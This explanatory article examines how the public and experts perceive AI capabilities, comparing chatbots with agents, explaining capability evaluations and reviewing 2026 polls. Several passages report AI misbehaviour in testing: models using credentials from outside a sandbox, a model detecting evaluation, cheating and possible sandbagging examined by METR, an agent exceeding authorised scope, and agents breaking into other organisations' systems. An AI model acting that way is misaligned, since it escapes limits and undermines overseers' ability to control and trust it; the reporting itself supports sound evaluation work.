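# How the Public and Experts Perceive AI Capabilities, and How Test Results Change Their Views

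## Chatbots, agents and capability tests

People's opinions about artificial intelligence rest largely on their impressions of what particular systems can do, which they get from their own use, news coverage, company demonstrations and published tests. The system most people know first-hand is a chatbot, a program that answers a user's messages but takes few or no actions of its own. Since about 2024 companies have also been selling agents, which run the same kind of AI model in a loop with software tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Whether someone expects too little or too much of AI depends partly on whether they are thinking of chatbots or agents.

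### One request, two systems

Both products start from a language model, a program that continues a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the owner of an online shop finds that the checkout charges the wrong tax whenever a customer enters a discount code. The owner pastes forty lines of the program into a chat window and asks what is wrong. The model has only those lines to work from. Its reply says that the code calculates the tax before subtracting the discount, and includes a corrected version. The owner copies this into the program, runs it, gets an error message from a different file, pastes the message back and receives a second suggestion. The owner has to do all the running and checking, so the repair stops if the owner gives up.

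With an agent, the owner types the same request. Between the owner and the model there is now a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The work then goes as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the request, together with a list of available commands: search the files, open one, change one, run the program's automatic tests.
2. The model produces a command, for instance a search for every place where the program calculates tax.
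3. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.
4. The model produces another command in the light of that result. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

In such a run, the agent might reproduce the fault, find a second copy of the calculation in the refund code, change both copies, break a test, undo half the change and try again. After sixty commands, the owner gets a summary, which may be all they read.

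Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives nearly the same definition in its developer guide *Building effective agents*: agents are typically models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". But some of its customers use the word only for systems that run independently for long periods, and others apply it to software that follows a fixed sequence of steps. Agents are well suited to programming because the model can check its work against automatic tests. Accordingly, Willison (2025) describes coding agents in *Designing agentic loops* as brute-force tools for solving coding problems.

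The chatbot and the agent in this example could use the same model. They differ in the software around the model and the permissions that come with that software. Companies often sell both through the same account. A person can therefore use the newest model every day without ever seeing it work as an agent.

### What stays out of sight in a chat

A shop owner who has only used a chatbot has seen a model write code, but has no evidence on whether it would choose sensible commands, notice that a test had failed for an unrelated reason, or undo a bad change.

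Long jobs are even harder to judge from single replies. If a job has 200 steps, each of which succeeds or fails independently, and any wrong step ruins the whole job, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes about 13% of the time ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). At 99.9%, it finishes about 82% of the time. In a chat, where each reply is roughly one step, few users would notice the difference between one bad reply in a hundred and one in a thousand. This calculation is simplified, since agents can detect and repair some of their mistakes and some mistakes cause others, but small differences in reliability do have a large effect on long jobs. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Users who judge by single replies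 may therefore expect a system that gives impressive answers to complete long jobs that it cannot, or overlook that a later model whose answers look about the same may finish jobs at which the earlier one nearly always failed.

Capability tests can also use far more computing than a chat, where a reply usually takes hundreds or thousands of tokens. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allowed up to 100 million tokens for an attempt at a simulated network attack. The model was still making more progress with more tokens at that limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. Chatbot users don't see these gains because they get an answer within seconds or minutes and move on.

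Users may also get answers from a weaker system than they think. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2 and to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5.2. When a Fable user asks for high-risk security work, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), Anthropic's filters block the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, replies instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI restricted GPT-6.2 Astra so tightly that the company considers it less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks, although the newer model does better in OpenAI's attack tests, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports. A member of the public who tests these models' hacking skill in a chat will therefore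 underestimate it, as the companies intend.

### Capability, propensity and impact

Three abilities in particular are hard to see from a chat. The first is cyber offence, which means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to break in, steal data or take control. The second is completing long autonomous tasks, those that would take a skilled person hours or days, without approval at each step. Researchers track progress on these tasks with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The third is self-directed behaviour, which is anything a system does that nobody asked for, such as going beyond the limits of its task or using a password it has come across.

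Cyber offence and completing long tasks are capabilities, or things a system can do when someone directs it. Self-directed behaviour is mainly a matter of propensity, or what a system tends to do unprompted. It also requires some capability, since a system that cannot escape from a test environment will not do so, whatever its tendencies. AISI was careful to specify that Claude Mythos Preview could attack vulnerable networks when testers "explicitly directed" it and gave it network access. The finding does not show what the model would do without such instructions.

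A model can become more capable while its propensity to overstep falls, and Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 are a fairly clear example. The model found 89.6% of 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures in Mozilla's own scans. Anthropic also ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In most scenarios, escape was the only way to solve the task. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The propensity figure is less trustworthy than the capability figure, because according to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 flagged that it might be under evaluation more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges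 that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

A system's real-world impact also depends on who has access to it, what they attempt and what stands in their way. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, call the general problem the "evaluation gap". In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, they warn that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Impact may also be greater than test results suggest, because a modest capability available to millions of people may matter more than an impressive one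 that a company keeps to itself.

### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do under stated conditions. AISI's test of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, followed the usual sequence of steps.

Testers first choose tasks. AISI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", with difficulty levels from technical non-expert to expert. It added a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and it remains useful as long as it shows differences between systems. AISI began in 2023 by questioning models through chat and has since had to build harder tests.

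Small details of the harness can change a test result. When Anthropic's engineers were building an agent for a programming benchmark, their model made mistakes with file names after the agent moved out of the program's main folder, because the tool accepted locations relative to the current folder. They changed the tool to require the full location every time, and the same model then used it without error. A tester who had kept the original tool would have recorded a worse performance and could easily have blamed the model.

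Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. It matters because an honest success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, while a failure may come from a lack of ability, a poor prompt, a small budget, an awkward tool or deliberate underperformance. Mythos Preview failed on a second AISI range, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. Successes also need checking, because models can cheat. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how this review helped METR judge strategic underperformance unlikely and revealed many cases of cheating.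 METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

The choice of score affects what readers conclude from a test. Mythos Preview completed the whole 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Readers told only that an AI took over a simulated company network will form a quite different picture of these runs from readers told only that it failed seven times in ten. Which picture is more apt depends on the use. An employer wants reliability, while an attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt is independent and has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%.

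Finally, testers compare the result with human performance. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours for the full attack. In its work on long tasks, METR timed people with the relevant expertise and found that their times strongly predict whether a model will succeed. Human times give newcomers a sense of scale that a percentage alone does not. They are a weaker guide to individual tasks, because AI systems sometimes fail at things that people find quick and easy.

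### Frontier systems in late 2026

By November 2026 developers were running a thousand or more agents on single projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting a known proof so that a computer can check it. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* puts the number of agents on that job at 1,000, and describes another project in which more than 1,000 agents built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days. Both are Anthropic's demonstrations of its own product. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed about a week later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and is its first public release to meet its "High"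 threshold for AI self-improvement. Even so, in the tests that Infobae describes, no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. The pace of development has probably quickened as well. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the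 evidence that METR found most informative.

### Calibration and the two errors

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they turn out right. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Someone who underestimates AI expects it to succeed less often than it does, and someone who overestimates it expects it to succeed more often.

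One person can overestimate an agent on some tasks and underestimate it on others. Suppose she gives the agent a 90% chance on each of ten tasks that look easy to her, such as booking a trip, and a 20% chance on each of ten that look hard, such as repairing faults in a large program. She therefore expects nine successes in the first group and two in the second, or eleven in all. If the agent completes six of the easy-looking tasks and five of the hard-looking ones, her total is exactly right. A researcher who checked only that total would miss that she overestimated the agent by 30 percentage points on the first group and underestimated it by 30 on the second.

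Whether a belief about AI capabilities is wrong depends on the conditions it refers to. The claim "AI cannot break into a company's network" is false of Mythos Preview when someone directs it at a small, weakly defended system it already has access to. The claim may be true of a well-defended network, and it is true in practice for a member of the public whose chatbot refuses the request. If a survey question leaves out these conditions, researchers cannot tell which belief they have measured.

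## What surveys show the public believes about AI

Most opinion polls about AI leave out such conditions, but they show fairly well what people picture when they hear the term. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked 5,119 US adults to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and language models (6%). Less than 0.5% named agents.

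Chatbots are what people most often think of first when asked about AI, though well under half name them. A first association is a crude measure, since a programmer who runs agents all day may still answer "ChatGPT". Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 51% of adults said they do not use chatbots, and only 24% use one daily or more often. Half of adults must therefore get their impressions of chatbots from elsewhere, such as the news, other people or films. Some respondents' first associations with AI were *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The survey also found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, so at least a tenth must read text written by language models without using a chatbot.

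The share of people with no experience of AI depends on the question. Pew's 51% refers to chatbots. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in March. Interviewers read out eight uses of AI tools, from research to companionship, and 27% of respondents volunteered that they had never used AI tools. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, and only 16% said they had not used or interacted with AI in the past month. A claim about what "non-users" think could refer to any of these groups.

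### How people think chatbots work

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. Mishra (2026) reanalysed the data in *How do people think AI works?*. Only 28% chose the most accurate option, that the chatbot guesses what words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script, and 6% that a person in the background writes the reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database.

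People who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database could overestimate it in some ways and underestimate it in others. They would probably expect it to be right about recorded facts, although language models sometimes make facts up. They would probably also expect it to be useless for anything nobody has written down, such as repairing a program it has never seen, which is too pessimistic. This link is a guess, because the survey did not ask respondents what they expected chatbots to be able to do. Knowing the right answer may not help much either, because a person who has learned that the system "guesses words" could easily conclude that it will never get through a sixty-step repair. The database answer is also less wrong than it used to be, since many chatbots now search the web before replying.

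Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much. Quinnipiac's March figures don't fit this worry very well. Only 21% of adults thought they could trust information generated by AI most or almost all of the time, while 76% said only some of the time or hardly ever. Many people may think the database is full of errors, or they may have no settled idea of how chatbots work and pick whichever option sounds familiar. Interviews in the United States and India offer some support for the second explanation. *Where Information Comes From*, from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), reports that interviewees lacked a clear vocabulary for what chatbots do and fell back on words like "thinking" and "reading". Interviews of this kind can't measure how common such talk is in either country.

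### How much people worry, and about what

How worried the public appears depends heavily on how the question is worded. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from 2026. When Pew asked in June whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, 37% chose a middle answer that Pew offered, 52% were more concerned, and 9% were more excited, a ratio of nearly six concerned to one excited. When Ipsos asked in October whether AI was good or bad for society, 57% said bad and 42% said good, a ratio of less than one and a half to one. More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, so that finding is more reliable than any estimate of the gap. Views in other countries may differ.

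Roser used only probability surveys, in which the pollster selects people at random, and left out panels that anyone can join. As an extreme example of how such panels can mislead, he cites a poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its own random panel, 3% agreed. YouGov, which ran several of the polls below, also uses members who sign themselves up, which is a reason for some caution about its results. Careless or joking answers probably distort figures for rare beliefs the most, because a few per cent of bad responses can multiply a 3% share several times over but hardly change a 60% share.

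In the October survey for ABC News and the Washington Post, Ipsos also asked 2,545 adults about particular dangers. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it. 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

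A month earlier, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". The gap between 73% and 33% comes largely from the wording, since someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can reasonably be concerned about it. The two results are close if only the strongest answers count, as 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were "very concerned".

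People worry more about what others will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. Drawing on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worry about people using the models to harm others. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, drew the same conclusion from his university's September results. In an earlier and much larger YouGov survey from late 2025, commissioned by Anthropic (2026), criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all ranked above AI "going rogue". This is probably one of the safer findings about public fears, because three surveys with different wording and methods agree on it.

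Annenberg surveyed 1,320 adults in its second wave, in June and July, and their answers can be compared by how much they used AI. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it at most a few times, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

| Expected impact of AI over the next 10 years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the US overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
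| Negative for employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Positive for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Positive for medical research (February–March wave) | 31% | 52% | 72% |

Heavy users of AI see far more benefit in it than people who never use it, but they expect just as much damage to jobs and privacy. Experience may teach people what AI is good for, or people who already expect good things from AI may be more likely to start using it. A survey of this type cannot distinguish between these explanations.

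In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI at all. Anthropic asked which harms concerned respondents personally, whereas Annenberg asked about the effect on employment in general. People seem to distinguish between the two. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned about their own.

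People who feel well informed about AI tend to have stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative. Among Quinnipiac respondents, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The shares who were very or somewhat excited were 44% and 12%, respectively. Respondents rated their own knowledge, which was not tested.

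### Before and after the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Americans' fears of losing control of AI hardly changed in Reuters/Ipsos polling, which provides the most direct before-and-after comparison. About 62% feared a loss of control after the incidents, much the same share as in August 2025.

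Views on the pace of development seem to have changed just as little, although these figures come from different pollsters. In February, 63% of Pew's respondents said that AI was advancing too quickly. In an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% thought it was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Differences in wording or answer options could hide a real change of several points.

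YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a mid-September poll for *The Economist*, reports a rise in general concern. But concern was already growing before the incidents. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. A further rise by September could continue that trend, and one poll from before the summer and one from after it can't show whether the incidents contributed.

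Annenberg's two survey waves give some idea of how fast such opinions normally change, because 1,241 people answered both, mostly before the incidents were widely known. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is well within the margin of error (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2). Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The survey could therefore detect a large shift, but people's overall expectations of AI didn't change much.

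The fear of losing control may have stayed level because many people never heard about the incidents. Some who did hear may have already been afraid and felt confirmed, so their fear could have grown stronger without changing the percentage. Others may have expected AI to behave like this and been reassured that somebody noticed. A pollster would have to survey the same people before and after, and ask what they had heard, to distinguish between these explanations.

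### Perceived risk and perceived capability

73% of Americans see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, but they could still underestimate what AI can do in cyber offence. The number of break-ins a person expects depends on both how often attacks succeed and how many there are. If one respondent believes that an AI attack works once in 1,000 attempts, but expects criminals to make a million attempts a year, she expects 1,000 break-ins. Another might believe that half of all attempts succeed, but expect only 100 attempts a year because he trusts companies to keep the best systems away from nearly everyone. He would expect 50 break-ins. The first respondent has more reason to call the risk high, even though she has a much lower opinion of AI's abilities.

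The question was vague in other ways too. It asked about risks that come with the growth of AI, so some respondents were presumably thinking of systems that do not exist yet. "AI hacking" can mean a criminal using AI or an AI system attacking on its own initiative, and CBS and YouGov found that people fear the two to different degrees. Some respondents may also have rated the risk as high because they think AI works poorly and will leave security holes wherever companies install it.

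Answers about risk reveal a little about how capable people think AI is. Someone who was sure that AI could never break into a computer system would be unlikely to call hacking a high risk, and someone who expects AI to eliminate many jobs must think it can do those jobs, or soon will. A high-risk answer therefore suggests that the person attributes some minimum level of ability to AI, at least in the future, but that minimum could be very low. An inexpensive program that writes passable phishing emails (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords) would be enough to make many people worry about hacking.

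Other answers in the same poll cast doubt on whether the public rates AI's abilities highly. Only 20% saw a big chance of AI making people more productive, and 38% saw little or no chance. If most Americans believed that AI was already very good at hacking, more of them would probably think it could help with office work, although a person might think that AI will replace workers without making any of them more productive. General dislike of AI may explain both answers more simply. People who dislike AI will tend to rate its dangers high and its benefits low without forming a view on what it can do, a tendency psychologists call the affect heuristic.

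In *The Economist*'s September poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In the October survey, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Yet Annenberg found that Democrats and Republicans used AI almost equally often. About a fifth of each group had not used it in the past month, and about a third were heavy users. The two groups may use AI for different things or read different news about it, but such a large gap between people with similar amounts of experience also suggests that answers about risk depend a good deal on politics and outlook.

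### Questions about performance

Few polls ask people what AI can do now, but Anthropic did so in November and December 2025, surveying 51,993 people aged 16 and over. It listed 14 workplace tasks and asked how well an AI tool "could perform this task today". Three quarters of respondents thought AI was as good as or better than humans at research, the highest figure for any task. The lowest was 44%, for service and support.

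These figures seem to suggest that the public does not think of AI as weak, but they are hard to check. "Research" might mean comparing hotel prices or designing an experiment, and AI was much closer to human performance at comparing prices. Respondents also had to decide whether the human was an expert or an average colleague, and whether the AI was a free chatbot or an agent with a large budget. Anthropic did not compare the answers with test results, so they don't show whether people were well calibrated. The answers also predate all the models released in 2026, and they concern ordinary work rather than hacking, jobs that run for days, or systems that exceed their instructions.

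Far more people rated AI highly at research (75%) than, a few months later, trusted its information most of the time (21%). The two views are compatible if people don't trust human researchers much either. People may also have taken the trust question to be about fake videos and invented news, which are also "information generated by AI." Low trust is poor evidence that someone thinks AI is incapable, since a person can refuse to rely on a system because it is good enough to deceive.

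When Quinnipiac asked about the pace of AI development in March, 51% said it was faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast, and 8% not as fast. Taken at face value, this means that most people whose expectations were wrong had expected too little. But the answers rely on people's memory of what they once expected, and those who were surprised by the last two years may since have overcorrected. In September 2025 Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Wiblin that 21% of Americans thought people were making AI a bigger deal than it really is, 36% thought they were making it a smaller deal, and 36% thought the descriptions were about right. So the view that AI is mostly hype was already a minority one, although "a big deal" may refer to its dangers as much as its abilities.

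Pew compared the views of more than 5,000 US adults with those of about 1,000 AI experts. The experts were more enthusiastic about AI, and people sometimes take the comparison as evidence that the public underestimates AI. But the experts were out of touch with the public in at least one respect. Nearly 80% of them thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, while only 27% of Americans said they did, a share that had risen to 36% by February 2026. The experts may have been partly right, since people often don't notice when they are dealing with AI.

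The comparison does not show which group better understood what AI can do. Among the experts, 51% were willing to trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public. If trust reflected beliefs about ability, this would suggest that the public thinks AI is much less capable than experts do. But 56% of the public were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of the experts, which would suggest the opposite if worry reflected beliefs about ability. At least one of these questions must therefore mostly measure something else, such as whom people expect AI to benefit.

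## How everyday use shapes expectations

People who disagree about what AI can do have often used different products. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports that in April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla and also worked at OpenAI, wrote on X about a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He attributed the gap partly to people who had tried a free chatbot in 2025 and were still judging AI by it. He also thought many people had missed the biggest improvements since then because these came in technical work, which most people never ask a chatbot to do. Karpathy relied on posts he saw on X rather than a survey, so his account is a hypothesis about what people believe.

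His example of a misleading product was ChatGPT's voice mode. Viral videos showed it failing at questions like whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Willison (2026) points out that people naturally expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest one, but voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. At the time, it gave April 2024 as the end date of its training data, so anyone who judged AI by those videos was judging technology about two years old.

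But Karpathy thought that even people paying $200 a month for the best models might not notice much progress if they asked only for recipes and advice. A chatbot that gave decent instructions for roasting a chicken in 2024 has little room to improve. The people most impressed, and most worried about hacking, used agents professionally for programming, mathematics or research. In a talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he dated the change to December 2025, when agents began to work coherently, and told people who knew AI only as something like ChatGPT to look again.

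### Why coding improved fastest

An AI system can be very strong at some tasks and weak at others that look similar or easier to people. This uneven capability, often called the jagged frontier, misleads users because human skills tend to go together. A person who can reorganise a large program can certainly work out that a car wash requires a car, but users can't safely assume the same of an AI model.

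Karpathy gave two reasons why programming pulled ahead: computers can check the answers, and the work pays. Checking matters because of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and developers reward the successful ones. A simplified version works like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a programming task that comes with automatic tests.
2. A computer runs the tests and gives each solution a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
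3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each result. If two solutions pass, the average is 0.25, so those two score +0.75 and the six failures score −0.25.
4. The program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce text like the solutions with positive scores and less likely to produce text like the others.

Nobody has to read the solutions, so developers can repeat this on a huge number of tasks. The tasks have to be of roughly the right difficulty, because if all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. There is no such test for a wedding speech. Developers can pay people to rate speeches, or train a second model to imitate the ratings, but people disagree about speeches, and a model may learn to earn higher ratings without writing any better.

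James Landay of Stanford thinks enthusiasts overstate what AI does for programmers. He told Eadicicco, in *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, that success at coding shouldn't lead people to expect the same in other jobs, because many of them don't have a structure that a machine can test the way it can test code.

Karpathy claimed that companies put most of their effort into what business customers will pay for, which seems likely, although he gave no figures. The improvement extends beyond programming, however. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) cites a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in which AI models matched industry experts on about 70% of the tasks. OpenAI designed the test and made the model it highlights, so the percentage warrants some caution. But if it is even roughly right, many office workers could see the gains too, provided they gave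 a model a whole piece of work instead of a quick question.

### How many people use paid systems and agents

Most ChatGPT users still don't pay. OpenAI had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying customers in December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying a Bloomberg story. About 8% of users therefore paid, up from about 7% in February. Both percentages count consumers and businesses together.

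Fewer still use agents. At the end of September, more than 35 million people a week used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or ChatGPT Work, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The figure excludes people who use other companies' agents, but even if it were several times higher, agent users would be a small minority. Not all of them are programmers. In June, when Codex alone had just over 5 million weekly users, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that about 20% were knowledge workers other than developers, and that their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as developers'.

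Bank records suggest that paying for AI is rarer among American households. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that about 2% of households had an AI subscription according to PNC Bank's card data, and about 3% according to Bank of America's. These are shares of all households, including many that don't use AI, and they probably miss subscriptions that employers pay for. PNC also found that the average subscription lasts seven months, so some people who no longer pay have tried the better products.

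Experts disagree about how much free users miss. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Eadicicco in early 2026 that free AI was like an eager but inexperienced intern and paid AI like a seasoned one. Landay saw little difference, because companies keep moving advanced features into their free versions. They could both be right if Landay meant the quality of answers and Etzioni meant the work a user can hand over. When Eadicicco wrote, Codex and Anthropic's Cowork agent were available only to subscribers. In December, OpenAI extended its personal agent, Dots, to the Plus plan, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026).

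Some people on paid plans never use the extra features. Among people who used ChatGPT's plan for large companies every month, 19% had never used its data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI also found that Plus subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message.

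These tokens measure how much computing a reply took, though OpenAI calls them "thinking capabilities" and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, called them "intelligence" (Fortune, 2026). A recipe doesn't need much computing. The heaviest users of most products use them far more than the typical user does, so a sevenfold gap doesn't show that the typical user is missing out.

At the other extreme, OpenAI's average engineer produces 99% of their output tokens with Codex and 1% with ChatGPT, according to the company. These figures understate how much engineers chat, because one long agent run can generate more text than weeks of conversation. Still, the people who build these systems have a very different experience of them from the public, whose most common use is basic information search, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*.

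These figures support Karpathy's claim that most people have not seen the strongest systems at work. They can't show what those people believe, because someone may know about agents from a colleague or the news. Low use also doesn't always come from low expectations. Axios describes "resisters" who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it.

### Whether experience corrects beliefs

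If unfamiliarity is the problem, experience might fix it. In a study of Claude conversations from one week in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and gave it harder tasks. The education needed to understand a user's request rose by almost one year for each year since sign-up. Typical tasks included AI research and revising manuscripts for longer-standing users, and writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing party food for newer users.

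Conversations with long-standing users were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. These users might have chosen tasks that Claude was better at, so Anthropic compared people within the same narrow type of task, which reduced the gap to about 3 points. When Anthropic also adjusted for the model, purpose and country, the gap was about 4 points.

Peter McCrory, one of the economists behind the study, told Axios in *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) that it "shows you can develop skills" for getting value out of a language model. The study more cautiously describes the results as consistent with learning by doing, but notes that early users may have been more technical to begin with and that people who got poor results may have left.

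A made-up example shows how large the second effect could be. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them write clear requests from the first day and succeed 75% of the time, while the other half write vague requests and succeed 55% of the time, so the average is 65%. Six months later, 40 of the clear writers and 20 of the vague ones are still using Claude. Their average is about 68%, although nobody has learned anything. Comparing only people who bring the same type of task wouldn't remove this difference, because clear and vague writers can bring the same tasks.

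Even if people get better with practice, the study doesn't show that their beliefs about Claude become more accurate, because Anthropic didn't ask users what they expected it to be able to do. Someone could learn to write excellent requests for market research and, encouraged by the results, expect far too much of an agent running unsupervised for a week. The success measure is also open to some doubt because Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. A more direct test would be to ask new users to predict whether Claude can complete particular tasks, then ask them again after several months, including those who had stopped using it.

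### When low expectations are reasonable

AI companies have a commercial reason to blame low use on a gap between the technology and its users. Early in 2026 Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's products, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that models could do far more than most people experienced day to day. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans sees such talk as a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning that too few people want it badly enough to make it part of their lives. He argues that a better model may not help someone who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week. They may be stuck in front of a blank screen, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

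Evans's main evidence is that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is less than three a day. This doesn't support his suggestion that these people used it a couple of times a week at most. Someone who sent 900 messages in four-message conversations had 225 conversations, or more than four a week. His broader point is better supported, since three messages a day is modest use of something companies sell as a transformation in how people work with computers.

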